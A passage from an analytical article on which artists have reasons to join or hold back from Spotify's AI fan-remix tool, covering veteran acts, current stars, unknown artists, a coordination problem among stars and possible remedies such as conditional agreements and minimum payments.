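Söderström has aimed his argument at acts from the 1980s and 1990s, and they do seem to have the most to gain. A band that no longer releases hits has few other ways to interest teenagers in its old songs. Its reputation is well established, so a bad fan remix is unlikely to change what people think of it. Many such bands also wrote their own material, so there are fewer songwriters to ask for consent.

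Some veteran artists have sold their rights. Universal bought Bob Dylan's songs in 2020 and Sony bought his recordings in 2021, so a remix of a Dylan record would need a licence from Sony even though Spotify already has one from Universal. (Dylan has no known position on the tool.) An act that has sold everything may also earn little from remixes, so Spotify would be asking it to consent to a risk while another company collects the money. If a singer has died, the heirs may have to decide whether the singer would have approved.

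A current star needs the income less and has more to lose. Suppose her songs get 50 million plays a month and fans' remixes add another million. At a third of a cent per play, the extra plays are worth about $3,300 before her label takes its share. Her share of the add-on fee might be much larger, but nobody can calculate it yet. However, some of her fans dislike AI and may object publicly, and an embarrassing version of her voice could spread just as she is promoting an album.

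She can also satisfy fans who want new versions by releasing an acoustic version or hiring a producer to make a remix, and she can approve the result before anyone hears it. If Spotify credits remix plays to the original on its charts, as the Financial Times reported, a star competing for the top position would benefit more than most artists. But the rule would help her rivals just as much if they joined too.

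An unknown artist risks almost nothing by joining but will probably gain very little. Fans choose songs they already know, so most unknown songs will attract no remixes. Exceptions might include a singer with 500 devoted followers who enjoy making things together, or one whose melody happens to catch on. For them, the chance may be worth answering two emails from Believe. Spotify needs unknown artists least, since few people will pay $4 a month to remix songs by strangers.

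Spotify will therefore probably find it easiest to sign artists whose songs would attract few buyers for the add-on. Veteran acts are the most useful exception. A launch built around famous songs from the 1980s and 1990s might attract many adults, but teenagers, who were the keenest on altering songs in MIDiA's surveys, may want current hits.

### Waiting for somebody else to go first

Even stars who want the tool to succeed have a reason to delay joining. The first famous singer to join would attract most of the headlines and complaints. That singer would also earn less than those who join later, because a tool with only one famous singer would have few customers.

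Suppose a star who joins alone would earn $20,000 in the first year but lose $100,000 because annoyed fans buy fewer tickets and T-shirts, leaving her $80,000 worse off. If 50 other stars joined with her, she would earn $200,000 and lose only $10,000, leaving her $190,000 better off. If all 51 stars face the same figures, they would all benefit from joining together, but each would lose money by joining alone. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it can keep a product from getting the artists it needs even when most of them would like to take part.

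Universal could deal with it by asking for conditional agreements, in which each star promises to join only if a certain number of others do. It could then announce them all at once, and the Grammys would be an obvious occasion. Spotify could also guarantee the first artists a minimum payment, although this would reduce the margin Luiga wants to preserve. In the example above, a guarantee of a little over $100,000 would be enough for the star who joins alone, because she would receive it instead of the $20,000. Neither company has announced such an offer.

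The research preview might also help. An artist could let a small group of her fans try the tool, then listen to what they made before deciding whether to open her songs to everyone. This would give her a better idea of the results than a meeting with Universal could. For this to work, Spotify would have to let her withdraw after the preview.

None of these measures would persuade an artist who objects to AI on principle. Outsiders can't yet tell how many of the missing stars are waiting and how many have rejected the tool for good, but the months after a launch should make this clearer. If most are waiting, others would quickly follow the first big names to join. If most object on principle, a successful launch would change few minds, and the catalogue would stop growing with many current hits still missing.

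Artists' incentives could also reverse once enough of them have joined. Creative Bloq warns that participation "could quickly turn into an economic necessity". An artist who refuses today gives up a small and uncertain income, but in two years she might also lose chart positions by refusing, which would make her consent less free than it is now.

A star who expects to join eventually therefore has to decide whether to negotiate before the launch or wait to see how much other artists earn and how their fans react. She can ask for more before the launch, because Spotify needs famous names to start selling the tool and will need each one less once it has plenty. She could ask for a larger share of the fee, a ban on voice swaps or a right to withdraw.
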